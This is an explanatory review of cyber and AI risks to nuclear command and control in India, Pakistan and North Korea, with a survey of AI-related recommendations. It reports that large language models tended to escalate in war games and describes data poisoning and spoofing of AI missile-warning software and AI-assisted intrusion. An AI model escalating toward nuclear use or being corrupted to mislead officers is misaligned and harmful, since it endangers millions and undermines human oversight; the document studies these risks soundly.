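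#### What a sealed canister changes

India has tested its Agni missiles from canisters, sealed tubes that protect a missile during transport and can also launch it. Bharat Karnad, an Indian strategist whom Ramana and Borja quote, welcomes the canisters because they would make the weapons "ready-to-fire" and allow launch on warning, or even a pre-emptive strike.

If the warhead is already on the missile inside its canister, a forged order has to deceive only one crew, and there is no slow physical step during which people might notice the forgery. The main protection is then the codes that authenticate the order and the rule that two people must act together. The experts in New Delhi worried that quantum computers might be able to break such codes.

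It is not certain that India stores warheads in the canisters. Ramana and Borja say only that doing so would make sense if the canisters are meant for quick launch. They also mention officials and officers who assured the political scientist Vipin Narang that control remained highly centralised, but Narang published those assurances in 2013, before India began testing the long-range Agni-V from a canister. The same question applies to India's missile submarine, since a crew on patrol cannot return to port to collect its warheads.

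### India's links and sensors

Most of what is public about India's nuclear communications comes from a 2013 speech by Shyam Saran, a former chairman of its National Security Advisory Board. He described secure links with backups, hardened against radiation and electronic interference. But Saran was defending the credibility of India's deterrent, and Ramana and Borja are sceptical of official claims that the system's survival is assured. A magazine reported in 1998 that orders would probably consist of agreed codes sent over several separate channels. If India did build such a system, an intruder would have to forge matching messages on more than one channel.

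India bought its Green Pine warning radars from Israel, and the United States said in 2005 that it was ready to help India with command and control and early warning. Ramana and Borja found no confirmation that this help arrived. Foreign equipment carries a supply-chain risk in principle, but nobody has reported finding tampering in India's nuclear forces.

Better radars would not give Indian leaders much more time, because Pakistan is so close. As with China, a spoofed warning would be much more dangerous if India moved towards launch on warning.

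The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) has published several papers by Indian and Pakistani specialists. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, Patil and Rawat (2025) see no prospect of automation in India's nuclear command in the short to medium term, because the government has other priorities and limited resources. Without automation, hackers have one less possible target. However, Patil and Rawat see India combining nuclear and conventional capabilities, including precision weapons and satellites that find and track targets, and they want extra training and procedures to prevent mishaps.

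The Indians in New Delhi were less worried about this overlap. They told the Americans that its extent differs between India and the United States, and that this should affect how often India reviews its safeguards. The two views are compatible if India has less overlap than the United States but the amount is growing.

Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, suggests an air gap between the launch command and the systems that provide warning and advice. The gap would keep an intruder in the warning network from reaching the launch system directly and would protect against a machine acting on false data. The intruder could still mislead the people who read the warnings and then give the orders. Her advice is for all nuclear-armed states, and she does not say whether India already follows it.

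### Pakistan: tight control until a crisis

Pakistan's prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, but Khan writes that the armed forces have effectively run the nuclear programme since 1977. The Strategic Plans Division, the military body at the centre of the system, stores the warheads, plans their use and passes on the authority's decisions. Khan believes that the warheads probably have built-in codes, which the division would release only after the authority had approved nuclear use. He doubts that the technology matches what the superpowers had in the Cold War. Pakistan does not publish such details, so his account of them is an informed guess.

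In peacetime, therefore, a forged order would face much the same obstacles as in India. The field unit would need the division to supply both the warhead and the code.

In 2012 Pakistan announced that it had a "fully automated" command and control support system, which it described as showing commanders what is happening and tracking missiles in flight. It did not say that a computer could order a launch. The greater cyber risk is probably that someone could alter what commanders see. Pakistan's nuclear network is separate from its conventional ones, but its National Command Centre combines information from satellites, drones and all three armed services into one picture. False data there could affect conventional and nuclear decisions at once.

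The peacetime protections weaken in a crisis. Since 2011 Pakistan has had the Nasr, a missile meant to deter an Indian armoured attack. Its range is only 60 to 70 kilometres, so it has to be near the front to be useful. Khan explains that moving warheads out of storage and dispersing them makes them harder to destroy but easier to lose control of. He thinks Pakistan is very unlikely to disperse its weapons unassembled, because they might not be ready in time.

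Khan expects Pakistan to adopt partial pre-delegation instead. Field commanders would have complete weapons, backup channels and clear instructions in case communications failed. Pakistani officials insist that central control would hold in all circumstances. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* that every nuclear-armed state eventually hands over the ability to use its weapons, whether or not it hands over the authority, and that only the timing varies.

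If Khan is right, an intruder might be able to cause an unauthorised launch by blocking the genuine channels, without forging an order, because the silence could bring the standing instructions into effect. Those instructions are secret. They might require a commander to wait or fall back, in which case blocking the channels would only cause delay.

Khan thinks Pakistan is unlikely to launch on warning, because the distances are short and its systems cannot yet provide timely, accurate information. But in a footnote he writes that India and Pakistan are increasingly moving towards ready arsenals with launch on warning. Both statements may be correct, since the main text describes what the equipment could support in 2019 and the footnote describes a trend.

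#### Who sees the whole system

Pakistani and American experts discussed Pakistan's safeguards online in May 2026. The summary, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), praises Pakistan's record but notes that only a few people have a day-to-day view of risks across the whole system. The Strategic Plans Division looks after the weapons, while scientists under the National Command Authority look after military fissile material. Dividing knowledge this way makes spying harder, but a weakness in the connection between two organisations may go unnoticed because each thinks the other is responsible for it. India has the same problem if it still divides its warheads among several bodies.

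The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, has collected expert views on cyber risks to nuclear command in South Asia. The experts mention old technology, insiders and attempted intrusions. These concerns are sensible, but they would apply to almost any nuclear-armed state.

### How each side sees the other

In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile landed in Pakistan. India blamed the launch on a technical malfunction, but several senior Pakistani officials suspected a deliberate test of their defences. Sultan, a dean at Air University in Islamabad, writes in *Nuclear 'Fail-Safe' Reviews and Risk Reduction Approaches in South Asia* (2025) that the incident raised serious doubts about India's control of its missiles, perhaps including the nuclear ones.

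The incident shows that an Indian missile can cross the border without a political decision. It is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because a missile stored apart from its warhead cannot deliver one by accident. It will become more relevant to them if India keeps more of its warheads mounted on missiles. No one has shown that hacking played any part in the incident.

Sultan also explains why Pakistan might loosen its own safeguards. India has more money, a tested anti-satellite weapon, hypersonic missiles and American help with cyber technology. Pakistani planners therefore feel pressure to make sure their weapons would "always" work when ordered, even if that makes it somewhat less certain that they would "never" be used by accident or without authorisation. After the 2022 incident, some Pakistani strategists wanted missiles on higher alert, though Sultan recognises that this would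 bring its own dangers.

Indians have their own concerns. Pakistan has made no pledge comparable to India's not to use nuclear weapons first, and it deliberately keeps its conditions for nuclear use vague. India must also consider China, with which it has another border dispute. Changes India makes because of China, such as introducing a longer-range missile in a canister, can still frighten Pakistan.

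Pakistani and Indian writers partly agree on remedies. Sultan and Jaffery (2026), both Pakistani, want the two countries to review their safeguards periodically. On the Indian side, Sanjay Mahindru has proposed a national review of nuclear risks, which APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* lists among its papers. Each country could conduct such reviews without trusting the other, which matters because, according to Sultan, their talks on nuclear confidence-building have been suspended since 2012.

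### The May 2025 conflict

In April 2025 gunmen killed more than two dozen people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and in May the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. Akhtar (2026) writes in *Stability Under Pressure* that almost 70 people died and that the ceasefire needed outside mediation, particularly by the United States.

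One of India's targets was the Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, the city where Pakistan's army and its Strategic Plans Division have their headquarters. India hit it with a BrahMos, the type of missile that had gone astray in 2022. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* reported that Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) gives the same account and lists the base among 11 military installations that India targeted. Both articles rely on one politician, who had a reason to emphasise how reckless the strike was.

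Sanaullah's figure of 30 to 45 seconds is still plausible. A BrahMos travels roughly one kilometre a second, so it would cover about 30 to 45 kilometres in that time. Rawalpindi is farther than that from Indian-held territory, so the missile must have been in the air for longer. Either Pakistan's sensors detected it late, which is common with low-flying missiles, or Sanaullah was counting only the time left after officers had identified it.

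His account shows that Pakistan may have almost no time to interpret an attack near its command centres, far less than the American president's ten minutes. It does not show that Pakistan had only 30 seconds to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because a country that does not plan to launch on warning can wait and see what the missile does, as Pakistan evidently did. The strike would have been much more dangerous if Pakistani leaders had taken it for the start of an attempt to destroy their command system.

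The account also does not show whether anyone could hack that system. The missile and the warning were both real. The officers could not tell what the missile carried because radar can show only its path, and better computer security would not have helped them. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to put false missiles on their screens.

Hackers were active in the conflict between India and Pakistan, but there are no reports that they targeted nuclear command. The Stimson Center's *India-Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution* describes accounts of a Pakistani military operation that disrupted power distribution and government websites in India. Hackers who supported India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority. These operations do not establish that either side could enter a guarded military network, but they show that both are willing to have such operations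 discussed in public, which the Stimson Center calls a departure from the past.

A lesser intrusion could matter if it came at the wrong moment. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* warns that an attack on communications adjacent to the nuclear system might make leaders act quickly for fear of paralysis. After the fighting, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms, would not tolerate nuclear blackmail and would not distinguish terrorists from the governments behind them. Many Indians think that anything less would let Pakistan's nuclear weapons protect terrorists. Under this policy, Pakistan may get little notice of the next strike, which could come while technicians are still working out why a link has failed.

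### North Korea: one commander and a few cables

A 2013 North Korean law reserved the final decision on nuclear use for Kim Jong Un. Cheon thinks Kim does not fully trust his generals and therefore probably keeps the warheads away from the missile units. Drawing on another researcher's work, Cheon suggests that the ruling party stores the warheads and that a special unit would take them to the missiles in wartime. Keeping them apart would protect against a forged order, as in India, but nobody outside the country has confirmed this arrangement.

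North Korea's armed forces communicate mainly by telephone, but also use radio and couriers. Defectors who had served as officers said they never trained with an automated command system, and Cheon believes that computer-based command reaches only the general staff and the corps headquarters. This lack of modern equipment gives some protection, because foreign hackers cannot remotely intercept messages carried by courier, and tapping a buried cable generally requires someone to get near it.

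Cheon reasons that fibre-optic cable probably links Kim's headquarters to the missile bases. The paper is inconsistent about whether nuclear orders share the conventional network. Cheon first calls sharing existing cables natural, then says that North Korea has probably built a separate, modern system to survive cyber and electronic attack. It is therefore unknown how far the nuclear and conventional networks overlap. The links to Kim are more clearly an attractive target, because authority is so centralised that without him there may be no one who can lawfully give a nuclear order.

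#### What the rocket debris showed

Chatham House's evidence about North Korea comes from foreign parts found in its rockets. Unal and Lewis report that most of the components recovered from the debris of the Unha-3, a three-stage rocket launched in 2012, were not under UN sanctions and came from Britain, the United States and South Korea. A UN panel also identified foreign parts in a rocket launched in February 2016, including pressure transmitters and a filter that protects a camera from electromagnetic interference. Unal and Lewis conclude from this that the missile programme "is vulnerable to cyber infiltration, at least through the supply chain".

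The debris proves that foreign parts got into the rockets, so a saboteur might have been able to put a doctored part among them. It does not prove that anyone could hack the rockets. A simple filter contains no software to infect, and, as with the Western chips in Russian missiles, a saboteur would not know where an ordinary part would end up. The debris also doesn't show how Kim would send an order. Unal and Lewis ask what North Korea's weakness implies for other nuclear-armed states, but the comparison may not hold, because a country under sanctions buys its parts in unusual ways.

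Many North Korean missile tests failed, and American newspapers described a secret American programme to cause the failures. Hacking has not been established as the cause of any particular failure, and new missiles often fail without sabotage. If the programme existed, it did not stop North Korea from successfully testing an intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-15, in November 2017.

#### The 2022 law

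In September 2022 North Korea adopted a new nuclear law, which Wan describes as a pre-emptive doctrine. According to the text published by the state news agency, the nuclear forces are to strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if an enemy attack endangers their command and control. The law also permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leadership or nuclear command is imminent.

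The law does not specify whether a cyberattack counts. Under a broad reading, cutting the cables between Kim and his missile bases could cause a launch, though an American or South Korean planner might see it as a way to prevent one. An intrusion meant only for spying, or even an ordinary cable fault, could also cause one if it came while the North Koreans were expecting a strike on Kim.

North Korea has good reason to exaggerate how automatic its response would be, because the threat is meant to deter such a strike. "Automatically" may mean that officers would carry out a prepared plan, not that a machine would fire the missiles. The threat is also hard to reconcile with Cheon's earlier description, because missile units could not retaliate immediately if the party still held the warheads and only Kim could release them. To make the threat real, Kim would have to hand over complete weapons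 and some authority to launch them before the attack, at least in a crisis. That would make it harder to disarm North Korea by isolating him, but would also remove the main safeguards against a forged order or a mistaken commander.

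## AI-assisted threats and what the studies recommend

Most of the studies so far deal with human hackers attacking computers that follow fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change both the hackers and the computers. Modern AI relies mainly on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

AI creates three separate problems for NC3, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the other two. AI can help an attacker break into a computer system. AI that a military has built into its own NC3 can be wrong, and an enemy can deceive or corrupt it. AI can also produce false information that reaches leaders through the news or social media, without anyone accessing a military computer.

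### How each problem could reach a nuclear decision

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, describes a scenario in which a state uses AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim responds as if someone had attacked its nuclear deterrent. This is the danger from entanglement that Acton described, and the victim's reasoning is the same whether or not the attacker used AI. AI might change how quickly and cheaply someone could carry out such an attack, and how many countries could manage it.

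Early warning is the clearest example of AI inside NC3. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. If an attacker corrupted a program like this, it might classify a harmless object as a missile. Officers would see a track that the computer had apparently already checked, and might tell the president they were confident in it. A corrupted program could also hide a real missile by classifying it as harmless.

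*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for NTI by Hruby and Miller (2021), describes two ways of causing such mistakes. In data poisoning, someone puts misleading examples into the system's training data, and the fault may stay hidden until the system gets something wrong. The other is spoofing, which can be very subtle against AI. A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can make a program misclassify it.

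A warning system can also fail without an attacker. Machine learning performs poorly in situations unlike those in its training data, and there have been very few real nuclear crises to train it on. Engineers would have to supplement these with simulated data.

False information could mislead officials without an attacker gaining access to a warning system. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, AI-generated fake videos (deepfakes) circulated widely. Su and colleagues think such material could have nuclear consequences even if no nuclear system uses AI. If a convincing video showed an enemy leader announcing a nuclear strike, a president would be very unlikely to fire missiles because of it, but an official who had just seen it might be more willing to believe an ambiguous radar report a few minutes later. Su and colleagues do not claim that the May 2025 deepfakes affected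 a nuclear decision, and they call for systematic study of such effects.

### From AI that launches to AI that advises

Early discussions of AI and nuclear weapons were mostly about machines that might act on their own. Unal and Lewis raised the subject only briefly in their 2018 Chatham House paper. Their main examples of automation were Russia's Perimeter system and the Kanyon torpedo, which they misdescribed. Later studies paid more attention to AI that gives people information and advice.

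SIPRI was the first of the three institutions to produce a long study of the subject. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) drew on a two-year project with workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States. They found that every nuclear-armed state had made AI a priority but that official sources contained little about its role in nuclear forces. They expected militaries to bring AI into nuclear systems slowly and steadily. They found it hard to imagine AI alone as the decisive cause of nuclear use, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

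Boulanin and colleagues also pointed out that AI could do harm before it worked. If a government thought a rival's investment in AI would one day let the rival find and destroy its missiles, it might build more missiles or put them on higher alert, even if the rival's project later failed. Petr Topychkanov, one of the researchers, warned against both overestimating the danger and underestimating "the risk of doing nothing", according to SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*.

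A year later, Hruby and Miller compared particular uses of AI rather than assessing the danger of AI in general. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, and became the US under secretary for nuclear security a month before NTI published the paper. Most of the uses were hypothetical, and the rankings are the researchers' judgments, not test results.

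| Use of AI | Possible benefit | Main danger | Hruby and Miller's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting communications | Detecting intruders; finding a working route for messages | The AI gives attackers something new to attack | Most beneficial and least risky |
| Decision support | Combining reports; suggesting responses | People trust mistaken advice | Useful if introduced carefully |
| Early warning | Faster analysis; telling missiles from other objects | Little real data; errors hard to notice in time | Helpful with current sensors, less clearly so with new ones |
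| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Avoiding missile defences | Unpredictable behaviour; hacking | Ban them, at least for now |
| Automated retaliation | Retaliation even if leaders are dead | An error could start a nuclear war | Avoid |

Hruby and Miller discuss a proposal for automated retaliation by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American military educators who argue that warning times are becoming too short for human decisions. They want an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. Like Perimeter, such a system would give an enemy less to gain by cutting off the country's leader. But it would remove the last person who might notice that a warning was false. Hruby and Miller also doubt that a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed, since the main purpose of the weapons is to deter one.

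By 2025 SIPRI researchers Chernavskikh and Palayer were also studying AI in non-nuclear decision-support systems, which organise information, predict events or recommend actions. They think AI is much better at some predictions than others. It can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys physical laws, but it may be poor at judging whether a foreign leader is bluffing. They also worry that a system may seem more capable than it is because it answers in fluent, natural language.

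In several war games, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tended to escalate. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest this may come from their training data or from their lack of any moral objection to nuclear weapons. These experiments are a reason not to let a chatbot manage a crisis. They are weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, because the main study Chernavskikh and Palayer cite dates from 2024 and models have improved a lot since then.

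#### How much AI is in nuclear systems now

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. One nuclear use of AI that is making progress is NC3 cybersecurity, which Hruby and Miller had considered the least risky. The low priority given to nuclear AI suggests that Boulanin and colleagues were right to expect slow adoption, at least in the United States.

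Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, gave a more urgent account in September 2026. She wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise and that its possible role in nuclear operations was "not a future concern". Her evidence comes mainly from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, where militaries used AI for tasks such as intelligence analysis and targeting.

The two accounts are compatible, because the Pentagon could put very little AI into its nuclear systems and still use AI to analyse the intelligence that a president reads before a nuclear decision. But the wars in Ukraine and Iran show only that militaries rely on such analysis in conventional war, and how much of it reaches nuclear commanders is not public.

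The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, is studying the question. Its staff discussed their findings with practitioners at STRATCOM's annual symposium, and *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) still describes those findings as "emerging". In the podcast episode *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (Reiner and Panda, 2026), the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, discusses all nine nuclear-armed states and what happens when AI advances faster than a nuclear culture built on caution.

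### How AI could help hackers

In 2021 Hruby and Miller reported that experts did not think attackers were yet successfully using AI to learn and improve their methods. AI has improved greatly since then. According to NTI, the American AI company Anthropic published evidence in September 2026 that governments and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations.

NTI also notes that governments are adopting AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little human control. An intruder's agent could try one approach after another without waiting for instructions.

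Hackers' attempts do not prove that AI can get into a guarded military network. How useful AI would be there depends on the network's equipment.

#### What transfers to nuclear systems

AI-assisted hacking most clearly threatens the ordinary computers around a nuclear arsenal. Contractors have office networks, engineers exchange designs, and factories buy commercial software and chips. AI that can break into a company can probably break into some defence suppliers too, which makes supply-chain compromise a greater concern. As governments modernise NC3 and replace old electronics with commercial parts, more of the system itself will face the same danger.

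It is less certain how much AI would help against equipment that is old, isolated or custom-built. Each of these features protects equipment in a different way.

Age alone is a poor defence against AI-assisted attacks. Old equipment may use unusual hardware and programming languages that an AI model has probably had less material to learn from. But old software can also contain flaws that nobody has looked for in decades, and a capable model might find them quickly if someone gave it the code.

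Isolating nuclear command and control systems from outside networks limits how much AI can help an attacker. However good an AI model is at writing malware, it cannot send that malware across an air gap. An attacker still has to tamper with a part, recruit an insider or find some other way in, though AI might help them choose which supplier to target.

Custom-built systems are hard to practise on. An AI agent attacking common software can try thousands of approaches on its own copy and learn from each failure. An attacker without a copy of a nuclear command system would have to experiment on the real one, where every failed attempt might alert the defenders. A state that had stolen the code or built a replica could let its AI practise without that risk.

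AI may help powerful governments more than terrorists in this field, because governments have the spies and engineers to supply what AI lacks. Unal's 2018 judgement that almost no one except governments could carry out such an attack may still be roughly right, although AI may make some of the work cheaper.

Nobody has publicly shown AI breaking into a working nuclear command system or producing a forged launch order that a crew would accept. Governments would keep any such test secret, so the lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that AI can't do either.

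AI also affects some steps of an attack more than others. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of getting in each time, and nothing else changed, the risk of a launch would be four times as high. But nobody knows the original risk, so the increased risk may still be tiny. The increase would be larger if AI also made the false warning more convincing, and smaller if defenders used AI to repair their systems first.

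### Which recommendation addresses which problem

Most recommendations concern AI inside nuclear systems. There are far fewer proposals for dealing with false information from outside.

| Recommendation | Problem it mainly addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | AI inside NC3, if it could launch weapons by itself | People may believe false assessments |
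| Testing standards | AI inside NC3 that is unreliable or easy to deceive | Situations that nobody thought to test |
| Limits on particular AI functions | The most dangerous uses of AI inside NC3 and weapons | Checking whether rivals comply |
| Fail-safe reviews | Potentially all three | AI may change soon after the review |
| AI for defence | AI-assisted intrusion | The defensive AI may itself have flaws |

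#### Human control

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control in some form. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint commitment in 2022. Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States affirmed the principle together in November 2024. Pakistan supported it the same year in a document from an international summit on military AI. Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

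The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has said that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical". This is encouraging, but it does not rule out replacing them later.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre 2024) urged nuclear-armed states to make this kind of commitment, and two years later Scharre and Depp called China's statement a valuable first step. Such a commitment requires little of governments and rules out the most alarming possibility, a machine that decides to start a nuclear war. But governments have not said exactly which tasks people must perform. Specialists describe a person who makes the final decision as "in the loop" and one who only supervises the machine and can intervene as "on the loop".

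American policy leaves unclear whether missile detection requires a human in the loop. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should be on the loop for missile detection, rather than in it, because machines are faster. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. This promise excludes the arrangement O'Shaughnessy wanted if detecting a missile counts as informing the president; otherwise, it covers much less than it seems to.

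Some countries without nuclear weapons have a different objection. Their officials fear that a promise to keep humans in control will make it seem acceptable for humans to use nuclear weapons. Because of this disagreement, the United States left the principle out of a political declaration on military AI for which it sought wide support in 2023.

#### Testing standards

Hruby and Miller call for much more research on how to test AI for uses where failure would be disastrous. They recommend trying AI in less dangerous military systems before putting it into NC3, and testing it continually after installation because an attacker might corrupt it later. Such tests would help against poisoned data and deceptive inputs, but would not stop a false video from spreading online.

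Nuclear warning systems are especially difficult to test because nobody can try them on a real nuclear attack, whereas a company can test a spam filter on millions of real messages. Even if a warning system recognised every one of a million simulated attacks, the result would be useful evidence only if the simulations resembled what an enemy would really do, and an enemy would try to do something the simulations had not included.

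Su and colleagues suggest that governments set stricter rules for riskier systems, as the European Union does for civilian AI. They also suggest a mechanism for shutting a system down in an emergency. In NC3 such a mechanism would need very careful design, because an enemy who could trigger it could disable the system. Officers would also need a way to work without the AI once it was switched off.

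#### Limits on particular functions

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that AI could help with maintenance by predicting when equipment is likely to fail. A mistake there might waste money or delay a repair, whereas a mistake in an automated retaliation system might kill millions of people. It therefore makes sense to limit AI by function rather than try to keep it out of nuclear forces entirely.

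Hruby and Miller suggest that governments promise never to develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons. They also want any AI that advises on a response to always include non-nuclear options. This modest rule could matter a great deal, because a president who is shown only nuclear options remains in control but may not think to ask for others.

Su and colleagues think a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would be achievable soon, because no such weapon is thought to be in operation. Russia's Poseidon torpedo may come close, though Hruby and Miller judged that it was probably only semi-autonomous. The ban might also have to cover conventional drones that can carry nuclear weapons, or a country could evade it by calling its drone conventional. Governments would find this broader ban much harder to accept, because they value autonomy in conventional weapons.

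Verification would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a human command to attack may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could change the software after the inspection.

#### Fail-safe reviews and AI for defence

NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to hold a new kind of fail-safe review that accounts for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central to decisions and that engineers could test the technology properly. NTI thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. It adds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear specialists do not understand advanced AI. A review would have to include both groups.

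This is probably the most useful recommendation for a government that does not know where AI already influences its nuclear decisions. Reviewers with access to secret systems could follow a warning from the sensor to the president and record every point where AI selects, summarises or interprets it. They could also examine how officials would check a suspicious video during a crisis. But AI changes quickly, and the last American review ended in 2024, so its conclusions about what hackers could do may already be out of date.

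Hruby and Miller think defensive AI could detect unusual activity in a network and might help identify the attacker. Defenders of custom-built systems also have an important advantage, because they have the code and an attacker may not. They can use AI to search it for flaws without time pressure, though this helps only if they can repair those flaws without breaking anything else.

The drawback of defensive AI is that it is one more complicated program to protect. An intruder might train it to ignore hostile activity or trick it into blocking a genuine message. Hruby and Miller also worry that if only one country had very good AI defences, its rivals might fear that it could attack their networks while its own stayed safe.

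#### What to do about convincing fakes

Su and colleagues suggest training officials and diplomats to recognise AI-generated material, as a defence against false information from outside. Training may help with poor fakes, but the best ones will probably become impossible to recognise by eye or ear. Officials would be safer relying on a trusted channel, such as a hotline through which they can ask the other government whether its leader really made a statement. Su and colleagues also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, and think these could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. As with interference in space, a hotline would help much less if the other government were to blame.

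### Is a human decision maker enough?

NTI argues that human control is "insufficient" if the people in charge rely on assessments from AI, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have to. One objection is that presidents have always depended on machines to detect missile launches. In 1980, a faulty chip produced a false alarm without any AI, and people caught the mistake.

People could catch it because they had other evidence. Petrov, too, had reason to doubt his computer in 1983, because it showed only five missiles and a real American attack would probably have involved many more. An AI system could remove this kind of independent check by combining all the evidence into a single answer.

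As a hypothetical example, suppose that a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a given night. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 1 in a million. Now suppose that both sets of data pass through one AI program before any officer sees them, and that the program has a 1 in 10,000 chance that night of falsely reporting an attack that appears to come from both sensors. The chance of a false alarm from both is now about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher, but the officers may still believe that they have the protection of dual phenomenology.

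AI could also reduce false alarms from the satellite and the radar. Agahi explains that it might compare a heat signal with signals from known missile launches, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. But the AI program could itself make a dangerous error. It is therefore safer for the program to check the sensors alongside the officers than for the officers to see the sensor data only through the program.

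Two problems make AI's mistakes harder to correct. People often cannot tell why a machine-learning system reached a conclusion. People also tend to accept the output of a machine that has usually been right, a habit known as automation bias. Hruby and Miller add that people may distrust a new system at first, so an officer could also ignore a correct warning.

Better explanations from the AI would help only up to a point because, as Chernavskikh and Palayer observe, people who fully understand a system may still lack the time to check its output. Hruby and Miller hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time. If AI cut the analysis of a warning from three minutes to one, the president would have two more minutes to think. But this gain would disappear if commanders then expected an answer two minutes sooner, or if a rival used AI to speed up its own attack. A launch-on-warning policy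 would make either problem much worse.

Relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them is also a danger in conventional war. On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and Agahi sees the strike as an example of this danger.

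A human analyst working from poor intelligence might have made the same mistake, so the use of AI in the war does not show that AI caused it. The strike therefore supports NTI's concern about the information people receive more clearly than it supports any conclusion about AI.

NTI is right that a human decision maker is not enough, but a person who can refuse to launch is still valuable when the machine is wrong, as long as he or she can discover the error. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. One such safeguard would be to give warning officers data from at least one sensor without passing it through the AI first. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly want operators to compare several sources and learn how to challenge an AI recommendation. Commanders would also have to accept that an officer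 who makes these checks properly will sometimes delay a warning that turns out to be true.

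## The methods, findings and recommendations compared

The main studies of cyber risk to nuclear weapons use very different methods but often reach similar conclusions.

| Study | Method | States covered | Main evidence | Central finding | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016 | Theory of crisis bargaining | Nuclear rivals in general | Logic and Cold War history | A secret ability to disable weapons makes its owner too bold | Backups and varied equipment |
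| Abaimov and Ingram, 2017 | Technical review | United Kingdom | Public sources | Submarines are most exposed before a patrol | Cyber protection at every stage of building |
| Unal and Lewis, 2018 | Survey of weak points | Mostly the United States | Public documents, press reports, an expert meeting | Thirteen areas may be open to attack | Risk assessment; security from the design stage |
| Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018 | Four scenarios | United States | Official studies, past malfunctions | Technical defences cannot give enough confidence | More time to decide |
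| Acton, 2020 | Analysis of escalation | China, Russia, United States | Known uses of shared systems | Spying may look like preparation for an attack | Presidential approval of risky operations |
| Lin, 2021 | Analysis of system design | United States | Technical and policy sources | Complexity makes NC3 easier to attack | Fewer functions |
| Levite and colleagues, 2021 | Joint Chinese–American study | China, United States | Public sources, expert talks | China may take any intrusion for an attack on its deterrent | Checks before each cyber operation |
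| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | Wargame | Fictional states | Decisions of 580 players | Access to a rival's NC3 breeds overconfidence | Mainly a test of theories |
| Saalman and colleagues, 2023 | Record of incidents | Mainly China, Russia, United States | Public incidents and government responses | Interference with satellites could provoke retaliation | Confidence-building measures |
| NTI's dialogue, 2023 | Unofficial talks | Russia, United States | Participants' judgement | Both countries face the danger | Keep out of each other's nuclear systems |
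| Su and colleagues, 2025 | Review of policy on AI | All nine nuclear-armed states | Official statements, expert writing | States endorse human control without defining it | Clearer standards |

### What most of the studies share

According to most of these studies, nobody can assume that a digital component is free of tampering. Unal and Lewis give the general reason that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every critical part at once. This is a good reason for caution, but it shows only that nobody can rule out tampering. None of the studies documents malicious code in a nuclear weapon or in a network that carries launch orders.

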